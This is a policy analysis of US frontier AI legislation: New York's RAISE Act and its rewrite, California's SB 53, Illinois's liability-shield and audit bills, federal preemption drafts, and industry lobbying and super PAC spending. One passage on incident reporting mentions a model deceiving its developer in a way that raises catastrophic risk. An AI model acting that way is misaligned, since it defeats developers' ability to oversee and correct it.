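New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53, a less strict bill. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act. This version would have banned companies from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, only after legislators had agreed to replace nearly all of it.

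Hochul often signs a bill instead of vetoing it once legislators promise to pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She signed the RAISE Act's chapter amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It repealed the June text and moved the law's effective date to 1 January 2027.

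### Three versions of the text

The table compares three texts from the New York State Senate: the bill Gounardes introduced in March 2025 (*Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the June 2025 version that both chambers passed, and the chapter amendment (*Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
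|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Third-party audit | Every year | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 5% of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models; 15% for later violations | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
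| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Same | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
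| A company's own use of its model | Counts as deployment | Counts as deployment | Does not count, but the company sends the state confidential risk summaries |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | None | None |

Suppose a developer's tests showed that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the June text, the developer could not have released the model without adequate safeguards, and the attorney general could have sought a fine and a court order. The final law only requires a large developer to describe how it considers such findings when deciding whether to release a model. If the developer's own framework allowed the release and the developer reported the test results honestly, it would break no rule. If it released the model against its framework, the state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation.

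The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the final law covers fewer incidents than the June text. The June text would have required a developer to report a serious failure of its safety controls if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. Most incidents now count only once someone has been hurt. The main exception, as in California, is a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

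The new revenue test exempts some well-funded companies. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) pointed out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese developers generally have lower revenue too. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

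In other respects New York's law goes further than California's. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that can write regulations and add reporting requirements. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and they face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they don't. The filing is a form of registration, which Sam Altman had asked the US Senate to consider in 2023, but the office can't reject a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

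### When legislators removed the audits

Law firms have given conflicting accounts of the audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual independent audit among the duties in the act Hochul signed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) said the "original" act had required audits and treated them as dropped by the 2026 amendment.

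The bill's successive versions show that legislators removed the audit requirement before they passed the bill, so Hochul could not have bargained it away. In the March 2025 version, section 1421(4) required a large developer to hire a third party every year to check its compliance, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish the report. The June version has no such clause, and its section 1421(4) covers incident reports. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly places the requirement in the bill as introduced.

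The final law follows SB 53 on outside checks. Large developers must describe their use of third parties, but apparently don't have to use any. Illinois did adopt an audit requirement in 2026, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed before it passed, according to Zimmermann (2026) in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

### Who wanted the bill changed

On 12 May 2025, eight trade associations and policy groups and one policy expert wrote to legislative leaders. Their letter, published by the R Street Institute as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), objected to the audit clause, which it cited by section number. It also objected to fines set as a percentage of computing costs, to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse, and to the bill's reach beyond New York. By 9 June, legislators had removed the audits, replaced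 the percentage fines with fixed sums, narrowed developers' responsibility for misuse, and limited the bill to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

This sequence suggests that the letter had some influence, but legislators were also hearing from others, and the groups had asked them to reconsider the whole bill. Parts of the letter were inaccurate. It warned that the bill might require official approval before a company could introduce a model, but no clause required this. It also said that fines depended on how many employees a company had, but the only per-employee penalty was up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower.

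The groups still opposed the bill after the changes. On 17 June, NetChoice, one of the signatories, asked Hochul to veto it in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025). Hedger argued that nobody could predict what "unreasonable risk" would mean for a technology with countless uses, and that making companies describe potential harms might violate their freedom of speech. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Meta belongs, asked for a veto the same day, saying that the bill would make developers responsible for uses they could not control (CCIA, 2025).

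This objection matters most for models that anyone can download. The AI Alliance (2025) told legislators that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York, because their developers cannot prevent misuse after release. The group's members include Meta and IBM, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. Developers of such models do have less control, but the bill banned a release only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta probably gained more than its rivals when the release ban was removed.

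Meta and Google did not sign the May letter themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. This shows they cared about such bills, but it doesn't show which changes they requested.

Anthropic criticised the bill under its own name. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that its co-founder Jack Clark outlined "some concerns" in June 2025. He wrote that key definitions were too broad or unclear, that 72 hours was too short a deadline, and that companies might not get a chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state acted. He also thought multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations posed a "real risk to smaller companies". He wanted state bills to focus narrowly on transparency, but preferred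 a single national rule.

Bores replied that some of this was misleading. He wrote that the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, and that courts typically reserve the largest fines for severe violations. He added that financial companies already report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that only a short initial report was required.

Bores was right that the bill exempted companies most people would call small. Clark's objection to the definitions was stronger, because reportable incidents included any "unauthorized use" of a model that showed an increased risk of critical harm, and a popular model may have many users who break its rules. But his call for a narrow focus on transparency fits poorly with Anthropic's position on SB 1047 a year earlier, when the company argued that disclosure alone was too weak.

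### Hochul's rewrite and the companies' praise

City & State reported that Hochul's first offer to the legislature in December matched SB 53 almost word for word. She wrote in her approval message that the June bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield, who quoted the message, attributed her changes partly to aggressive lobbying by technology companies. In the negotiations, legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, required companies to report incidents they reasonably believed had occurred, and secured the new office. They gave up the release ban and the test based on computing costs.

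IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, still preferred a national standard but called the combination of New York's and California's laws "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, had warned in June that the bill could squander New York's lead in AI. After Hochul signed it, Julie Samuels, the group's president, thanked her in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*.

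By then, the companies gave up little by endorsing the act, because SB 53 was due to impose most of the same requirements on them from January 2026. Anthropic's endorsement was at least consistent with what Clark had said in June. Legislators had since narrowed the definition of an incident, cut the fines and limited the law mainly to disclosure, although they had kept the deadline he disliked.

A second bill will be a harder test of companies' positions. Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 on 29 October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *New York Bill Would Raise AI Safety Regulations* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported that it would cover any company that has spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, whatever its revenue. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety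 practices and risk assessments. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, and a state office could limit the computing power a developer uses for training. The bill would restore, in stronger form, much of what legislators removed in 2025.

### Lobbying in Washington

Companies also spent heavily on federal lobbying. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the investigative newsroom of the government watchdog POGO, reported a spike in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and possible further regulation. The table gives company totals for 2026. Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and the others come from *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

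| Company | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January–June | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million |

Meta spent more in three months than OpenAI and Anthropic combined had in the previous six. But OpenAI's spending nearly doubled and Anthropic's nearly tripled, while Google's and Microsoft's stayed close to earlier levels. Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

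These totals are a poor guide to what each company wanted from AI laws. They cover every subject a company raised with the federal government, including data centres, and leave out state lobbying, so none of this money paid for lobbying in Albany over the RAISE Act. They also exclude payments to trade associations. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted about $20 million in first-quarter lobbying by eleven technology companies and their associations combined.

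### Whose money funds the super PACs

Election spending is easier to interpret when a group picks its targets for their position on AI. The best-known group is Leading the Future, a super PAC formed in 2025. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group's donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. In the same article, the group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

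Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described this network as backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, and said it aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. This description blurs the difference between OpenAI and its president, Brockman, whose donations OpenAI has described as his own. The distinction is fair, since an executive may have political views that the employer doesn't share. But Brockman helps run OpenAI, and the group's preference for federal rules is close to the company's.

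In 2025 Meta created two super PACs, one for elections in California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races elsewhere. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both companies used their own money, so their spending is better evidence of company policy than Brockman's donations are, although Anthropic did not control how Public First Action chose its candidates.

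### The Bores primary

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary winner was very likely to take the seat. By 17 June, six days before the primary, Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary. That was more than three times what OpenAI had spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Brown and colleagues reported that Bores's AI legislation had angered the group. Bores warned that the spending would deter other politicians from trying to regulate the industry.

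Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting Bores. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. More AI-related money therefore supported Bores than opposed him, at least among the groups Brown and colleagues counted.

Bores still lost the crowded primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). The result is weak evidence about what voters think of AI regulation, because they were choosing among several candidates on many issues. It doesn't show that the attacks worked either, since Bores might have lost without them. The spending could still deter other legislators, who now know that sponsoring an AI bill may bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, though they also know that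 the other side may pay to defend them.

The race complicates what both companies had said about the RAISE Act. In December 2025, Lehane praised the law on OpenAI's behalf. By June 2026, a group funded partly by OpenAI's president had spent millions to keep the law's sponsor out of Congress. The praise and the spending can be reconciled, since Lehane had also said that he preferred a national standard, and someone can accept a weakened law while opposing the politician who wanted a stronger one. Even so, Lehane's statement alone would have been misleading about how people at the top of OpenAI regarded the politicians behind state AI laws.

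Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Clark had criticised Bores's bill while it awaited Hochul's decision, but a year later groups that Anthropic helped to fund were Bores's largest known supporters in the AI industry. Anthropic may have valued him more as a likely ally in Congress than as the author of the bill, or it may have wanted to show legislators that supporting AI safety would not leave them defenceless. The spending was a much costlier signal than an endorsement, but it also had a private benefit, since a member of Congress who owed his seat partly to Anthropic's money would probably have listened when the company asked for changes to the next bill.

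## The campaign to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

While legislators in California and New York argued over audits and fines, several AI companies asked the federal government to stop states from regulating frontier models at all. They wanted preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

### What preemption is worth to a company

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject, even if it doesn't regulate that subject itself.

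The wording of a federal ban on state AI laws determines which laws it overrides. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explained that a ban on state laws "relating to" AI would remove any law with a connection to AI, while a ban on laws that "expressly regulate" AI would remove only those that name it. When the wording falls between these extremes, courts usually look at what the state law does. In one case, federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California banned the sale of certain pork. The Supreme Court held that the federal law overrode California's because the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses".

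What a company gains depends on what replaces the state laws. Suppose it costs a company *a* to comply with one state's law and *b* to adapt its work for each further state. With *n* states, the total is

a + (n − 1)b.

If a company spends *a* to comply with the first of *n* state laws and *b* on each additional one, a single federal law with the same duties would save it (*n* − 1)*b*. This is the cost a company is complaining about when it objects to a "patchwork." A ban on state laws with no federal replacement would save the company its entire compliance cost. With invented figures of $5 million for *a* and $100,000 for *b*, fifty laws would cost $9.9 million, and a uniform law would save $4.9 million of that. Three laws would cost $5.2 million, and a uniform law would save only $200,000.

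### The requests of March 2025

Early in 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for a national AI plan. OpenAI's submission, signed by Lehane (2025), put preemption first. Companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing information about risks and letting agencies test their models. In return, they would receive liability protections, including relief from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane cited the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. That August, his letter to Newsom proposed much the same exchange to California, which could grant it without Congress.

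Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures and warned that they would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. OpenAI repeated the warning that August. But Chinese companies could ignore a federal law almost as easily as state laws, so the argument supports lighter rules rather than uniform ones.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asked the administration to support preempting state laws that affect frontier models. It proposed replacing them with a national framework focused on security, and suggested that the Commerce Department create voluntary evaluations. Google also argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers, and it opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or help attackers. Like OpenAI, it did not offer to accept a binding safety duty in exchange for preemption.

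Meta mostly defended its freedom to release downloadable models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Anthropic asked the government to build the capacity to test models for national security threats, and that July its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* also called for transparency standards. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* found that the submissions generally favoured consistency among state laws but differed on how to achieve it. Lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta also supported preemption in 2025, though this is weaker evidence of Microsoft's position than a signed filing would be.

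### The moratorium

The House of Representatives soon went further than OpenAI or Google had asked. It passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, and Congress offered no federal safety rules in return. The clause covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, so it would have applied to software that screens job applicants as well as to frontier models. It made an exception for laws that promoted AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

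Supporters shortened the ban to five years to win votes, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) called the vote a clear rejection of the ban but argued that pressure to centralise AI policy would persist. Seven weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation.

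Anthropic had opposed the moratorium. In a *New York Times* essay that June, quoted by Quartz, Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years. He warned that it would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard instead.

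The position strained Anthropic's relations with the administration. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* had already identified the company as an opponent of the president's main legislation. In October, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressing the company's common ground with the administration and again advocating a national standard.

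Amodei opposed the moratorium because it would have removed state laws before anything replaced them, which is consistent with his preference for a federal standard. As CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* noted, Amodei's June 2025 essay already accepted that states could pass narrow disclosure rules and that a later federal standard could override them. In 2025 a transparency standard seemed to be enough for Anthropic to accept overriding state laws, but by June 2026 the company was asking for far more federal regulation in return.

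### The executive order

Congressional supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A group affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption, according to Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025).

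In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and promised to "check the most onerous and excessive laws" in the meantime. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) described the order as a continuation of the failed bills. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS.

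But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that preemption would "require an act of Congress". The order therefore only partly met OpenAI's and Google's requests and left the companies with the same duties under state law as before.

Any act of Congress would need votes from both parties, as the legal foundation WLF (2026) pointed out. To get Democratic votes, supporters of preemption would have to offer some federal regulation.

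### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published such a bargain as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, each developer would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to check its compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate. These reviews would combine an audit with part of an independent evaluation, neither of which California or New York required.

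The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates frontier models, which was receiving $15 million at the time. States would lose the power to write their own rules on AI development, but their attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

According to that document, the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would also override a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated content. A federal agency would develop voluntary watermarking standards instead. Companies promised at the White House in 2023 to develop watermarks, so the draft would have turned a legal duty back into a voluntary commitment.

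Bullock expected courts to go further. The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training and safety testing. Bullock thought that under that definition the draft would almost certainly override Texas's ban on building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and might override laws that developers can obey only by training a chatbot differently. Trahan's office said that general laws against such material would survive, but the Texas rule is specific to AI.

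Two days before the draft appeared, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) took a new position, that Congress should override state laws on frontier safety only once there was a "comprehensive federal framework" with yearly audits and, eventually, compulsory federal testing before release. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism", because states would develop the rules and Congress would then adopt them. It also said the law should not give companies "blanket safe harbors", whereas in 2025 it had asked for liability protections.

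This was a large change in OpenAI's offer, but accepting disclosure duties from Congress would add little to its costs, because two states had already enacted the same duties and a third was about to. The audits and federal testing would cost more, so the change is harder to dismiss as tactical.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that state laws might disappear years before OpenAI's proposed federal framework was ready to replace them. Congress can override state laws with a sentence, but OpenAI's plan depended on testing methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. OpenAI's phrase "in place" leaves unclear whether the framework must be operating or only passed by Congress.

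Anthropic (2026) asked for more that same month. It said Congress should leave state laws alone unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in Anthropic's own proposals, which included independent evaluation and a way to block or deter dangerous releases. Even then, Anthropic wanted preemption to cover only the specific functions Congress had taken over, and it said obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

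The draft met neither company's terms in full. Its ban on state laws was broader than either had proposed, and testing models before release remained voluntary. Bullock pointed out that it also did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate, so it fell well short of what Anthropic wanted. It was stricter on audits than OpenAI's plan, though. Google's trade association, TechNet, said the draft should advance a "long-overdue conversation" about national rules, but did not endorse the draft.

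House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft on the day it came out, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft*, 2026). Bullock considered the draft's safety rules the best yet proposed in Congress, but thought it would do more harm than good without narrower preemption. Trahan's later FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own draft bill raise the same question of how much state law to displace.

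### Fifty laws, or three

Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the draft, argued for preemption on the grounds that fifty different laws would make it harder for American companies to compete "while doing little to improve consumer protections" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

Bullock opposed the draft as written but supplied better evidence for the second half of her claim. Illinois requires audits, but the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed standards. Auditors may therefore compete by being lenient. In California, xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that described its precautions only in general terms, and the state cannot reject it. A federal agency could set minimum standards, license auditors and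 draw on classified knowledge of weapons.

The first half of the claim, about cost, is weaker. The table compares the three state laws on frontier models with the federal draft, using the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis and the laws' terms.

| Duty on large developers | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
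| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes | Every six months |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | Up to $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| File ownership and business details | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these duties conflicts with another. A company could satisfy all three states by writing one framework, reporting every incident within 72 hours, hiring an auditor for Illinois and filing some extra forms. In the earlier formula, *b* is small and *n* is three. The 781 bills Lehane counted were proposals on every kind of AI issue. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier models failed while the moderate ones became law. The complaint about differing rules is stronger for laws on hiring software or chatbots,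 which vary more, but OpenAI and Google both aimed their 2025 requests at frontier models.

Weak state laws are a good reason for Congress to pass a stronger one, but it could do so without overriding the states. Republican support, however, depended on preemption. Because these three state laws are similar, the public would lose little if Congress replaced only those laws and did so with stricter rules. Bullock called that "a very reasonable compromise".

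Companies would save more from blocking laws that states have not yet passed. The three existing laws could diverge, since New York's new office can add reporting requirements. Bullock also expected states to pass stricter laws between 2027 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, for example, would limit training. Those limits regulate development, so a federal law on the draft's terms would have blocked them for as long as the freeze lasted.

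## Illinois: a liability shield and an audit law, 2026

In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators considered one bill that would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophes and others that would have made them hire outside auditors. OpenAI supported the first in April, then disowned its central provision in May, when it and Anthropic both endorsed an audit bill. In Illinois, the same companies faced opposite proposals within a few weeks, whereas the disputes in California and New York took place months apart, before different legislatures, so a company's position could change from one to the next for many reasons.

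### What the shield covered

Illinois Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on 4 February. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more than $100 million of computing power. It dealt with "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

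A developer would not have been liable for such a harm if it:

1. had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
2. had published a safety framework and followed it up to the model's release;
3. had published a report with the model, summarising its risk assessments and what it did about the risks it found.

The first condition would have changed the law most. People can normally sue a company for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove, because the company must have known of a serious risk and disregarded it. Liability already gives a company too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company could pay. The shield would have removed even that reason for a developer that met its other conditions, except for precautions the developer had promised in its framework or would be reckless to omit.

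The other two conditions were easy to meet. In the framework, a developer had to give only a "high-level summary" of its tests, thresholds and precautions, and it could state that no outsider had assessed the model. It could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar framework could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed the code, so they could probably have claimed the shield without doing anything new. Lehane had proposed the same two routes to Newsom in August 2025, although SB 3444 was more specific about what a federal agreement must contain.

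Victims could still have sued a developer that acted recklessly or failed to meet the bill's conditions. They could also have sued over smaller disasters, or over harm that arose in ways the bill didn't cover, such as a cyberattack that people directed with a model's help. The bill protected only developers, so victims could have sued whoever misused the model too. Oddly, a careless developer might have owed damages if its model helped to injure 99 people, but nothing if it helped to injure 100.

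### The arguments in April

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified in favor of SB 3444. She warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said state laws could work if they led towards a federal system, according to PPC Land (2026), drawing on Wired's reporting. A spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

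Neither statement explained why victims should lose the right to sue. One argument for a shield is that a lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer for a crime someone else committed. Another is that the promise of protection might persuade companies to publish frameworks and follow them, but this would only change their behaviour if they had to do something new to earn the protection.

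Legal scholars criticised the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when its activities are highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", though he is not neutral, having worked with legislators elsewhere on bills to increase developers' liability. Lior's point holds for nuclear power. As PPC Land noted, American nuclear operators are responsible for accidents whatever their intent, and the industry pools its insurance. Those pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Charlie Bullock, who later criticised the Great American AI Act, suggested that Illinois require AI companies to carry insurance.

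Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since the shield did not cover reckless conduct or smaller harms. Anthropic's position matched its comments on SB 1047 in 2024, when it wanted the threat of liability to make developers careful. Anthropic would also have qualified for the shield, so it was opposing a benefit to itself, though one it had little chance of receiving.

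Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have banned large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and required them to have a safety plan that would prevent such a risk if followed. Companies with popular chatbots would also have had to assess and reduce dangers to children. Munis reported that developers would be liable for harm to a child, but the bill only let the attorney general seek fines and gave families no new right to compensation.

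In 2024 Anthropic had asked California not to let the state judge a framework's contents before a catastrophe was imminent. SB 3261 would have given Illinois that power. Anthropic had also written in 2024 that more prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, and it supported this bill two years later.

### OpenAI disowns the shield

SB 3444 was in trouble before OpenAI changed its position. By 14 April, Cunningham himself had told Politico it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people in an Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His group commissioned the question, which apparently did not mention the bill's conditions, so opposition to SB 3444 itself might be lower, though it would have to be much lower to help the bill.

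On 11 May, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that put a new AI law into SB 315, a bill left over from 2025. In written testimony to the Senate that week, Niedermeyer said, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*, quoting Transformer's report). She wrote that OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, but had been "silent on the provision" about liability, which some people took as an endorsement. OpenAI now supported SB 315, as did Anthropic.

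OpenAI's explanation is partly believable. The parts of Niedermeyer's April testimony that journalists quoted were about consistent rules, not lawsuits. The company also told Politico that month that it wanted "similar penalties as California and New York for non-compliance", which SB 3444 did not contain.

But the shield was hard to overlook. The bill required developers to publish a framework only if they wanted its protection, so without the shield it would have required almost nothing. OpenAI had also asked the federal government for liability protections in March 2025. When journalists asked about the shield in April, the company defended the bill and waited about a month before saying it disagreed with the main part of it.

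The Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 on 21 May and the House passed it by 110–0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cunningham signed on as a co-sponsor. His own bill had never left committee, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, with Anthropic's representatives present.

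Transformer described SB 315 as a continuation of SB 3261, but SB 315 took its title from another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), and left out several of SB 3261's strictest duties.

| Provision | SB 3444 (shield) | SB 3261 (Anthropic's first choice) | SB 315 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Condition of protection | Required, and must be adequate | Required |
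| Releasing a model with unreasonable catastrophic risk | No ban | Banned | No ban |
| Yearly third-party audit | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Does the auditor report parts of the framework too vague to check? | No audit | Yes | Not expressly |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | None stated | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
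| Victims' lawsuits | Barred for critical harms if the developer meets the conditions | No new limit | Existing rights preserved |

### How the audits work

Illinois became the third state to regulate large frontier developers in this way and the first to require yearly audits of them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's legislators had removed a similar requirement in 2025. SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the same revenue threshold for its main duties as the California and New York laws. The audits and the duty to publish a framework start on 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to hire an auditor.

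The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. It can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that it read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

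The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor must describe any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, whereas SB 3261 would have let the attorney general inspect the full report.

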